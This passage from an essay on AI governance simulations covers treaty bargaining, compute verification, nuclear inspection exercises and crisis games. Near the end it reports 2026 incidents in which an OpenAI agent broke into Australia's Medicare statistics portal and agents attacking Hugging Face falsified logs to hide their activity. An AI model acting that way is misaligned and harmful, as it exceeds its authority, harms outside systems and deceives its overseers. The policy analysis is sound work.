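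Scher and colleagues also outline how governments might reach the full agreement in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs above an agreed size. The classroom clause is similar, so it is a plausible early step for governments that don't trust each other enough to agree to a ban.

### Fallbacks and approval at home

In the sample brief, once the American scientists put the risk at 30%, the two sides had 17.5 of the joint project's 90 points to bargain over.

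In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a game on two levels. Governments negotiate with each other at one level, and at the other each has to win approval at home from legislators, ministries, companies or voters. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a government's "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

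Suppose the US Senate will reject any treaty that gives the United States fewer than 75 points. China still needs 9.5, so only 5.5 are left to bargain over, and the most China can get falls from 27 points to 15. This makes an agreement less likely but strengthens the American negotiators, who can truthfully say they can't accept less than 75. If the Senate insists on 82, no deal is possible, because the two sides need 91.5 points and only 90 are available.

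American negotiators who misjudge the Senate might still sign a deal worth 70 points that the United States then fails to ratify. Putnam called this involuntary defection, because the government meant to keep its promise but could not. China would have good reason to worry about it, since a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can sometimes avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a later president may find such an agreement easier to abandon.

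China's legislature is unlikely to defy the country's leaders, but the army, ministries and large companies may still resist a treaty. If the brief covered domestic politics only for the United States, students would conclude that China can promise anything it likes.

### Two games about a pause

Fallbacks seem to explain why the two AI Futures sessions mentioned earlier ended differently, with a pause led by the United States succeeding and one sought by China failing. In the first session, the American fallback was to win the race while accepting some risk that AI would take over. China made a counterproposal to improve the deal, but even Brazil, an economic partner, would not support it because it feared opposing the United States.

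In the second session, China could put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power and even lead on safety, but neither would persuade an American government and a leading company that weren't worried about a takeover. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to acquire anything else the Americans wanted. The sample brief has the same imbalance.

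The two games show that both endings are possible under the organisers' assumptions. They also suggest a testable explanation for the different outcomes, but they can't confirm it. If each game had an even chance of ending in a pause, regardless of who proposed it, a success followed by a failure would happen one time in four. The AI's goals were also drawn at random, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous AI in the second game.

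The organisers could test this better by keeping the AI goals the same each time, having players swap sides, and running each version perhaps ten times. They could then add a third version in which China has something valuable to trade. If pauses were more common in that version, the explanation would look much stronger.

### Where the committee misleads

The most obvious problem is the pressure to agree on a text before time runs out. When delegates have one hour left and still disagree about fine-tuning, they can write that parties will notify "significant" training runs "as appropriate". Everyone can vote for this because it requires almost nothing. Real diplomats do the same, as the weakened duties in the Council of Europe's convention suggest. Vague wording is therefore realistic, but it is a mistake to count it as success.

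One reply is to let the committee fail, as the Glasgow game does by requiring consensus. In the debrief, the lecturer can then reveal each delegation's fallback and ask whether failure was the right result. With both risk estimates at 5%, the sample brief has no deal that both sides should accept, so a class that reached agreement would have made a mistake.

Many Model UN conferences also give awards to the best delegates. Judges can easily see who speaks well and who leads a group of sponsors, but they are less likely to notice a delegate who quietly persuades two others to reject a bad clause. A delegate who wants a prize may therefore compromise on something the real government would never give up. Organisers can instead reward delegates for following their brief, or give no award for performance. Janzwood did not grade the simulation itself. Her students wrote a position paper in groups,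 then individual reflections and self and peer assessments, and the whole exercise counted for 15% of the course grade.

The third problem is that the simulation has no legislature. Delegates in a committee can trade away an industry at home without facing anyone who works in it. An organiser could add ratification by keeping one member of each delegation out of the negotiation to play its legislature, with a separate brief listing what voters and companies will tolerate. These players would read the finished text and accept or reject it without amending it. The organiser could require the United States, China and three other countries to ratify the treaty before it enters into force. To simulate delay, the organiser could announce that two years had passed and ask whether the limit of 10^26 FLOP still made sense.

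This would take perhaps another hour, and the legislators' votes would depend on briefs the designer made up. But students would at least have to think about approval at home while drafting, and might leave out a clause they knew they couldn't defend there.

Some designers also want to test the text of an agreement. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) advertises a session in which Bath Spa University and Auracelle AI Governance Labs would present a simulation designed to test whether a treaty clause holds when a coalition breaks up or an opponent tries to exploit it. The idea is sensible, but the announcement includes no results, and a clause that survived the simulation could still fail against attacks the players didn't think of.

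Finally, students may leave a committee believing they have made international law. Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments, so passing the notification clause would not legally bind the countries that voted against it, and generally would not bind those that voted for it either. A lecturer can make the difference between a recommendation and an obligation clear by having students rewrite "calls upon states to notify" as "each Party shall notify" and asking which delegations would still vote yes.

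Resolutions can still lead to treaties. In 1961, the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature seven years later. If efficiency triples every year, a compute limit proposed in a resolution would be about 2,200 times too high by the time a treaty opened for signature seven years later.

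## Verification and cheating

A government could agree to the notification clause, train a model above the limit and tell nobody. For the treaty to have any effect, someone would have to find out, convince the other parties of the violation and persuade them to respond. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator can reduce all of this to a single ruling.

### A private question after the treaty

Intelligence Rising has an optional rule for cheating, which applied in the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicates how easy defection would be. The more effort the parties put into verification when they made the treaty, the harder defection is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that usually at least one party defects, and that the defector is a team with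 a lot of AI research capacity.

This gives players a reason to bargain over inspections before they need them, but most didn't do so. Although deception was common in the 43 games, players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies.

Even if at least one party usually cheats, most players may still comply. Suppose four parties sign a treaty and each independently has a 20% chance of defecting. The chance that all four comply is 0.8^4, or 41%, so the chance of at least one defection is 59%. With two parties it would be 36%, and with ten it would be 89%. An organiser who wants to know how often players cheat has to record whether each party cheated, because a count of broken treaties depends heavily on how many parties signed.

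The question may also encourage the behaviour it measures. A player who might never have thought of cheating is privately asked whether to do it, and can cheat by sending a message. To cheat, a real government would need chips, electricity and a large staff who all kept quiet. If a team wins by reaching advanced AI first, the scoring also gives it a motive to break an agreement to wait. So the rule illustrates why a treaty without checks is fragile when the parties have a lot to gain, but it provides almost no evidence of how often governments would defect.

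It also leaves out what may be the hardest promise to enforce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China agrees to let Western states build their own advanced AI even if China builds it first. China could break this promise once it had the system. They think the parties would have to build safeguards into the AI itself and let one another check that they were there, which would require unprecedented cooperation on a sensitive national security technology.

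### How many checks are enough

A lecturer can give students detection probabilities to argue about instead of just calling a verification regime "strong". Suppose a treaty body makes five independent checks on each party, and each check has a 20% chance of catching a violation. The violation escapes all five checks with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the body catches it about 67% of the time.

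That may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose a party gains 10 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 4 if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating yields 10(1 − *p*) − 4*p* points on average, which is negative only if *p* is more than 10/14, or just over 71%. With five checks, a party that cares only about points should cheat. A sixth check raises the chance of detection to 74%, so cheating loses points on average.

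The parties could also increase the penalty. If a party lost 6 points instead of 4 when caught, the body would need to catch only 62.5% of violations, and five checks would be enough. This works only if the other parties are willing to impose the penalty, which they may not be if it means giving up trade with a large economy.

All these figures assume that the checks are independent. If five teams of inspectors work from the same list of data centres, written by the host government, all five will miss a data centre that isn't on it. This is one reason *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which should still work if another fails.

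### Accusing the innocent

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant party, and the other parties punish every accusation with the same 4-point penalty.

| Checks | Chance of catching a cheat | Average result of cheating | Chance of accusing an honest party | Average result of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | +0.59 | 23% | −0.90 |
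| 6 | 74% | −0.33 | 26% | −1.06 |
| 7 | 79% | −1.06 | 30% | −1.21 |
| 8 | 83% | −1.65 | 34% | −1.35 |

Six checks are no longer enough to deter cheating, because although cheating now loses points on average, complying loses more. Complying becomes the better choice only with eight checks, and by then the body is accusing a third of the honest parties. The body would do better to investigate each accusation before anyone imposes a penalty.

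Violations are also likely to be rare, which makes an alarm harder to interpret. Suppose one of 100 data centres is hiding a banned training run, and a test catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average, the test will flag 0.9 guilty sites and 4.95 innocent ones, so only about 15% of flagged sites are guilty. Students who hear that the test is "90% accurate" will probably expect a far higher figure.

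If the body runs a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged sites and accuses only those that fail both, about 77% of the accused will be guilty. But it will catch the violator 81% of the time instead of 90%.

These error rates are invented, and in at least one important case no real ones are available. Several proposals rely on power consumption to detect large training runs, which use a lot of electricity for long periods. But Samar Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that no published study gives a false-positive rate for this method. Other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look much the same from outside.

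### What inspectors would look for

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, and different methods help with each. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a party declares is what the party says it is, and that the party isn't doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared.

Chip accounting means tracking AI chips from the factory onwards. It is feasible because so few companies make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could trace many of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million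 would remain unaccounted for.

Inspectors could also visit data centres to count chips, install cameras and take measurements, but they can't be at every site all the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses cheaper remote inspections, including live video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It proposes using such methods first to enforce American export controls, which would also test them for a later international agreement.

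Records of training runs would show what the chips had been doing. A developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals and record which data it used. Inspectors could then choose a segment, rerun it from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different kind of record, based on the data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips. This would provide raw evidence of how a party used its chips, but the method doesn't cover undeclared chips.

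Whistleblowers could reveal either kind of violation. How likely they are to do so depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 100 engineers independently had a 1% chance of reporting a banned run, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. If the government needed only 20 engineers, the chance would fall to 18%.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
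| Registry of new chips | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research (Ansari) | Chips that went missing before it began |
| Data-centre inspection | Usable now (Ansari) | Needs many inspectors and can't be continuous |
| Records that inspectors can rerun | Needs research and development (Ansari) | Covers only declared runs |
| Counters built into chips | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) | Existing chips may need replacing |
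| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |

"Usable now" applies to ordinary inspections. Ansari also cites a proposal for much stricter ones, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but according to the proposal these aren't yet feasible. Overall, he finds that the methods that would be most useful between rival governments are also the least developed, which is discouraging for anyone drafting a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that nobody has yet shown all the pieces working together.

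Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, arguing that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access. If a chip can't record what it has been doing, for example, an inspector can monitor it on site. This may well be right, but the host then has to let foreign inspectors into a building full of commercial and military secrets.

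### Finding a hidden data centre

Whether anyone can enforce the limit depends partly on how strict it is. A facility with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

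The table also shows how long each facility would take to break two of the limits discussed earlier, based on the H100 speed that Scher and colleagues calculated for their draft treaty.

| Hidden chips | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant | 117 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial cooling | 3.2 years | 12 days |
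| 100 | A container | 32 years | 117 days |

A facility small enough to pass for a hotel would need more than three years to cross the classroom clause's limit of 10^26 FLOP, but a single container could cross the stricter draft's limit in four months. A delegation may therefore have to choose between a limit that prevents more and one it can check. That choice gets harder as training becomes more efficient.

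These sizes assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government were trying to, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. It also finds that existing proposals pay less attention to hidden chips than to monitoring known ones. The paper itself leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what should happen after someone detects a violation.

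### Practising on a mock bomb

Nuclear inspectors have spent years working on the conflict between access and secrecy. In *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010), the two governments describe an exercise in dismantling a nuclear weapon under foreign supervision. The fictional Kingdom of Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and it invited inspectors from the fictional Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to follow one bomb through the process.

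Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed Torland, and the United Kingdom played the non-nuclear Luvania. Reversing the roles reduced the risk that British staff would give away real weapon secrets, and it let each side see the problem from the other's position. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

The teams met twice. In December 2008 the inspectors toured the mock facility and negotiated what they would be allowed to do. In June 2009 they returned for the dismantlement, which took several days. The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector and covered up sensitive equipment. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads supplied by the hosts, who read every page before it left the secure area.

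The inspectors needed to know whether a closed container held the material Torland had declared, but they weren't allowed to see the radiation measurements, which could reveal how a real weapon was built. The two countries had therefore jointly built an information barrier, a device that measured the radiation, compared it with the declaration, showed a green or red light and deleted the data. Both sides had to take part in the design, because an inspector who sees only a green light has to trust the device that produced it.

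Between measurements, Torland's staff sealed containers and rooms while the inspectors supervised. The inspectors had marked each seal with glitter set in glue, and later compared photographs of the random patterns to check that nobody had swapped a seal.

Some of the lessons would be hard to discover in a discussion. Seals began to peel off painted walls, and vehicles proved almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors kept asking for more than the teams had agreed in December, and the hosts became less accommodating. The hosts learned to be careful about granting requests one at a time, because facts that were harmless individually might together reveal a secret.

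The biggest unsolved problem was what the two governments call the initialisation problem. The inspectors could follow an object from room to room with high confidence, but they couldn't prove that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with. Similarly, AI inspectors might prove that nobody had altered a company's training records since the company handed them over, without being able to tell whether the records were complete at that point.

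Both teams ended the exercise highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what their report calls "obvious weaknesses" in the procedures. The teams had become friendlier during the week, and the inspectors had felt growing pressure to deliver what they had agreed because they knew other countries would scrutinise their work. Afterwards, the teams identified several points at which Torland could have diverted material or fooled the inspectors. Participants' confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether an inspection would catch a determined cheat.

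Confidence in a verification process can disappear quickly. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and the United Kingdom ran an exercise between two fictional nuclear powers, Tachonia and Avalonia. The teams negotiated which equipment to use, then how to use it, and then carried out the inspection, according to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016). FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from the exercise that the participants' shared confidence in the process was easily disrupted.

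Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States later formed a partnership called the Quad. In October 2017 they held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons storage base in England, which the Quad described as the culmination of two years of work. The exercise's main innovation was a multinational inspection body. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, report that this body succeeded within the exercise, and that countries with and without nuclear weapons were both able to contribute. This is encouraging for an AI treaty, since countries without leading AI companies will want a part in checking those that have them. But the organisers were judging their own exercise, and the four countries were already friendly.

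An agreement may also need political will more than better inspection techniques. *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse*, a study by the British defence think tank RUSI, surveyed Europeans who work on nuclear non-proliferation. They gave political obstacles to disarmament a higher priority than technical ones, and a substantial share didn't understand how the Quad's work supported British disarmament policy. A class could likewise concentrate too much on the technical problem and design an excellent inspection system for a treaty that neither China nor the United States has any reason to sign.

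### What a class could copy

Simulations that reduce verification to a strength score, as Intelligence Rising does, teach less about it than organisers sometimes say. The score can teach students that checking matters. If they spend nothing on inspections and the treaty collapses, they will probably remember why. But it doesn't teach them how to check, and it would work the same way if the designer renamed it "trust" or "goodwill". Players never handle evidence, and when the facilitator announces that someone has cheated, everyone knows it is true.

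The nuclear exercises made participants gather evidence and judge how strong it was. Luvania's inspectors felt they had learned a lot by working in the field, but they were professionals describing their own experience, so their opinion isn't evidence that students would learn as much. The peeling seals are better evidence for the method, because anyone can check whether a seal stays on a painted wall.

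A class can copy the main features without a mock bomb. In an invented 90-minute version, one team plays the host, a government with a large data centre, and another plays foreign inspectors. The lecturer secretly gives the host team a card showing whether it has cheated. Some hosts should be honest, or the inspectors will soon learn to accuse everyone.

The teams spend the first 20 minutes negotiating which documents the inspectors may see. The host has a chip register, electricity bills, a training log and a staff list, and the log contains a trade secret that the host must protect. The lecturer can act as the information barrier by reading the log and answering only yes or no to a single question written by both teams, such as "Does it list every run above 10^24 FLOP?" Students will find that the question's wording matters a great deal. They may also notice that the lecturer can honestly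 answer "yes" only by knowing whether any runs are missing from the log, which a real device could not determine.

Baker and colleagues propose using sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, so that inspectors can compare the total with what the operator declared. Suppose that in a check of this kind, the register shows 16,000 H100 chips, which could provide 480,000 chip-days over 30 days, but the declared runs add up to 400,000. The missing 80,000 chip-days could have produced about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The host says that a sixth of the chips were out of service. The inspectors can ask for repair records, look for a drop in the electricity bills or request an interview with an engineer, but the host may refuse anything that the teams didn't agree to at the start.

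The gap is too small to break a treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP by itself, but it is seven times a limit of 10^24. The inspectors then write a short report on what they found and how confident they are, and the host writes a reply, as Torland did.

A third team, playing the other governments, reads both documents and votes on whether to punish the host. The lecturer reveals the card only after the vote, then has the hosts and inspectors swap roles and play again with a new card. If the governments punished an honest host, its players will probably bargain much harder over access in the second round, and the inspectors will have less evidence.

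## Bargaining in a simulated crisis

The organiser of a crisis exercise gives players less time than inspectors have to check a chip register, so the players have to bargain while the facts are still changing and each of them knows something the others don't.

### How organisers build a crisis

Organisers have four main tools: injects, short deadlines, private messages and missing information. The invented half-hour of play below uses all four. An American company's AI agent has accidentally shut down hospitals in Osaka, but no player knows this for certain.

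| Minute | Inject | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cyberattack has closed hospitals in Osaka | Everyone |
| 5 | An American company's agent probably did it during a test | United States |
| 8 | Analysts see a 60% chance that Washington ordered the attack | China |
| 12 | Shutting down every agent would cost a month of training | The company |
| 15 | Japan will name the attacker in 15 minutes | Everyone |

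The American team has an embarrassing explanation that is probably true. The Chinese team has reason to doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. If private talks take five minutes, each of the four parties can speak to every other party only once before Japan's deadline, so nobody can go back to check one story against another.

The organiser chose the 15 minutes, though players will probably leave feeling that events overtook them. Without the message to China, the same half-hour might have ended in an apology and an offer to pay for repairs. A class that wants to know why its crisis escalated can start by rereading the injects.

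### Two moves at Georgia Tech

The half-day exercise that Georgia Tech students designed for faculty included a possible biological attack, cyberattacks and rising international tension. The players received a preliminary World Health Organization report on AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The player for China quickly closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns. Georgia Tech reports that these measures caused global confusion and economic instability. The player for OpenAI used the line "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan" to push for lucrative military contracts as tensions over Taiwan grew.

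Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said he could not have predicted China's response, and that it "tells us so much about how unprepared countries might react". One move by one academic at an American university is weak evidence for that. China kept its borders largely closed for almost three years during the Covid pandemic, so a player who remembered this may have thought closing them was the obvious choice, in which case the move reflects what the player remembered about China.

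Organisers also tend to remember a session for its strangest moment. Suppose ten players make six moves each, and each move has a 2% chance of astonishing the organisers. The session then has a 70% chance of including at least one astonishing move, even though each player behaves normally 98% of the time.

The students could learn more by giving the same report to a dozen players, some representing Brazil or France. If those players closed their borders too, the report's wording would explain the closures better than anything about China. The surprise is also useful to the students as designers, because it shows them that their scenario needs to specify which medicines and components would stop moving if China closed its borders. They can research that.

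The OpenAI player's move is less surprising. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, American technology companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policies. However, that game's designers had put autonomous weapons on the technology tree, and in both exercises the players may have assumed that a company would pursue profit. The Georgia Tech group ended by discussing how profit motives could distort access to information and speed up an arms race. That is a good topic for a debrief, but a student who wants to know how AI companies deal with armed forces would learn more from the actual contracts between them.

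### Why a generous offer can fail

In the Osaka scenario, the parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives this as one reason rational governments might fight a war when a deal would leave both better off. Another is what he calls a commitment problem, which can arise even if nobody is hiding anything. The parties can find a deal they both prefer to fighting, but at least one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

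Suppose the United States is a year away from AGI, China is behind, and there are 100 points to divide. If China acts now, perhaps with a cyberattack on American data centres, it expects to get 30 points. The United States would keep 40, and the conflict would destroy the other 30. If China waits until the United States has AGI, it expects only 5.

The United States offers China 45 points to hold back. This would leave the United States with 55, so both sides would do better than in a conflict. But if the United States can withdraw the offer once it has AGI, China may end up with only 5. If *p* is the chance that the United States keeps its word, holding back is worth 45*p* + 5(1 − *p*) points to China. This exceeds the 30 points China would get from a conflict only if *p* is above 62.5%.

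A bigger offer doesn't help much. The United States could offer up to 60 points before it would rather face the attack, and China would still need to believe it had a more than 45% chance of getting them. Giving China part of the original 45 points in advance works better, provided the United States can't take them back.

| Points paid before AGI | China's total if the promise holds | China's total if the promise fails | Trust at which China is willing to wait |
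|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 15 | 45 | 20 | 40% |
| 25 | 45 | 30 | 0% |

Finding something safe to offer is difficult. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism is behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. In negotiations over AGI, advanced chips are an obvious example of such a thing. If the United States hands over enough of them to reassure China, China may overtake it, and the Americans will have to wonder whether China will keep its promises. Cash poses a similar problem, because China could spend it on computing power.

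Players of Intelligence Rising have fought over this kind of asset. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in about a third of their most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized chipmaker TSMC's factories. The seizures set American companies back considerably and sometimes helped China.

### Attacks by the side that is behind

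The facilitators of Intelligence Rising explain attacks by the trailing side much as Fearon would. They say that without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, the trailing side may see a rival's AGI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. Even an AGI that reliably does what the US government wants may not reassure China. The facilitators often saw strong work on AI safety undone because a trailing state started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its own values.

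They conclude that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments is often necessary for a good outcome. In the example above, China expects 5 points after the United States gets AGI, and such a guarantee would raise that number. If China were certain of keeping 35, it would have no reason to attack, and the United States wouldn't have to offer anything else.

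But the winner could break this promise too. If a broken guarantee would leave China with 5 points, China needs to be more than 83% confident that the winner will keep it, compared with 62.5% for the offer of 45 points. The winner may have to give up less to keep a guarantee than to make a large payment, which would make the guarantee easier to believe. Still, the calculation suggests that a treaty guarantee would need to be backed by safeguards built into the AI itself.

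Both sides would also have to accept that a form of government they oppose might last indefinitely. The facilitators say they often find this difficult. Even the meaning of autonomy is unclear. If China got AGI first and let other countries use its system, but the system followed Chinese censorship rules, would those countries still be autonomous?

The evidence for autonomy guarantees comes from facilitators' recollections of a game whose scoring already gave trailing teams a motive to attack. The attack in the example also depends on the score being set at 5 points. A lecturer could run the exercise once with 5 points and once with 35, then ask students in the debrief what evidence would persuade them that one number is closer to the truth.

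The facilitators also say that military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and encouraged teams to rush to deploy their systems.

### The last round

Races in Intelligence Rising often led to negotiations near the end of the game. These rushed talks usually failed to satisfy both sides, and teams often broke the agreements in the closing minutes. The facilitators recommend building trust over years instead. That may be right, but players who know a game is about to end have another reason to break their promises.

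Suppose two governments each get 3 points in every round in which they cooperate. A government that cheats gets 5 points in that round, but trust then collapses and it gets only 1 point in each later round. With four rounds left, cooperating throughout is worth 12 points and cheating immediately is worth 8. With two rounds left, both are worth 6. In the last round, cooperating is worth 3 and cheating is worth 5.

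The problem can spread to earlier rounds. If both governments expect to be cheated in the last round, neither has much reason to behave well in the round before, and so on back to the first. Few players reason that far ahead, but many will notice when the class is about to end, and may cheat then.

The simplest remedy is to keep players from knowing which round is the last. After each round, the facilitator rolls a six-sided die and ends the game on a 1 or 2. Players can expect three rounds on average, counting the current one, so cooperating is worth 9 points and cheating is worth 5 + 2 = 7. This works only if the chance of continuing is high enough. If the game ended on any roll from 1 to 4, cooperating would be worth 4.5 points and cheating 5.5.

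A lecturer who needs a minimum length could play four rounds and then start rolling, which adds two more on average. About one game in eight would need at least five rounds after the first four, so the lecturer should book the room for longer than the game is likely to last. Otherwise the players will work out the last round from the timetable.

Organisers can also give teams a reason to care about what happens after the session ends. They could award half the points for the state of the world ten years after the last turn, so that a team that wins by wrecking the global economy loses much of what it gained. Or they could start next week's session where this one stopped and have the teams swap countries, so that students have a good reason not to ruin a country that they may have to run next.

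These remedies don't remove a last round that is built into the scenario. If AGI gives one country permanent control over everyone else, bargaining ends when AGI arrives, and players are right to treat the turn before it as their last chance. Organisers should avoid confusing this assumption about AGI with the end of the class, which is set by the timetable. One way to separate the two is to play two or three more rounds after a team deploys its system. The winner then has to decide whether to honour its promises, and everyone else can see how much power they have left.

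### What larger crisis wargames found

Games that have more players and are designed for comparison give a reason to doubt that frightened governments will rush to attack. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, told The Record that she usually divides people into groups of four to six and gives them cabinet roles, such as head of state and finance minister. She compares the result to a National Security Council meeting about a crisis.

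In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect the risk of nuclear war. They varied whether a group's own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability and whether the group had a cyber weapon to use against the other side's system. They called the design quasi-experimental, meaning it compared groups under different conditions without all the controls of a true experiment.

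Schneider and colleagues used games to test three ideas: that uncertainty about technology leads to pre-emptive attacks, that it leads to restraint, and that certainty leads to escalation because a confident side targets its enemy's nuclear forces. In the games, fear of a cyber vulnerability did not appear to create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers saw more danger in overconfidence, because players who trusted their cyber weapon had an incentive to campaign more aggressively against the other side's nuclear forces.

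The sample of 580 players is large for a wargame, but members of a group decide together, so researchers have to compare groups rather than individual players. With four to six players in each, there are between 97 and 145 groups, spread over several conditions.

The result does not contradict the commitment problem either. A country with a flaw in its nuclear command system may still have most of its weapons, so waiting could leave it far better off than 5 points out of 100. Using nuclear weapons is also a much more extreme step than the cyberattacks common in Intelligence Rising. But the finding suggests that organisers should watch the leading team as closely as the trailing one, because a team convinced that its new AI can disarm its rival might start the conflict itself.

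Older games also give some evidence of restraint. In a 2018 analysis of American political-military wargames from the Cold War, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But the games' organisers almost never repeated a game with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions, so nobody can tell which features produced the restraint.

### When the warning comes late

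In a simulation, an inject (a scripted piece of new information) reaches the right player at the right moment, and the player knows it matters because someone wrote it for the exercise. In 2026, the Australian government received a warning about an AI incident, but it did not reach the right person at the right time, and the recipient had no comparable sign that it mattered.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released by the government. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

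| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
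| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am to a public address for reporting security problems, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which draws on reporting by Guardian Australia, says that staff checked the inbox once a day. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that the breach did not come up.

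The July attack on Hugging Face became known in a different order. Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, according to its own incident report, found that its agents had probably carried it out. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

An organiser could copy these delays. In a game with one-month turns, for example, the facilitator could secretly note in the first turn that a company's agent has broken into a foreign government's computers. In each later turn, the company has a one-in-three chance of finding out. The chance that it still doesn't know is 44% after two of these later turns and 20% after four. Once it knows, the company's players decide whom to tell and how. The government team might receive 20 messages a turn with time to read only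 five, so a vague warning could easily go unread.

Students could then negotiate a reporting rule. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies still decide whether to disclose such incidents, though Australia's government has accepted all the recommendations of a review of the Medicare case and plans legislation in 2027. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the 18 recommendations include mandatory reporting within set deadlines.

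The wording would matter here as much as it did in the compute clause. If a company had to report within 72 hours of discovering a breach, OpenAI would have had to warn Australia by 15 August. That is almost four weeks earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the breach. If the 72 hours started at the breach, OpenAI could not have complied, because it didn't yet know about the breach. Students who want faster warnings would therefore need a second clause requiring companies to monitor their agents.

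### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, on the technology's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

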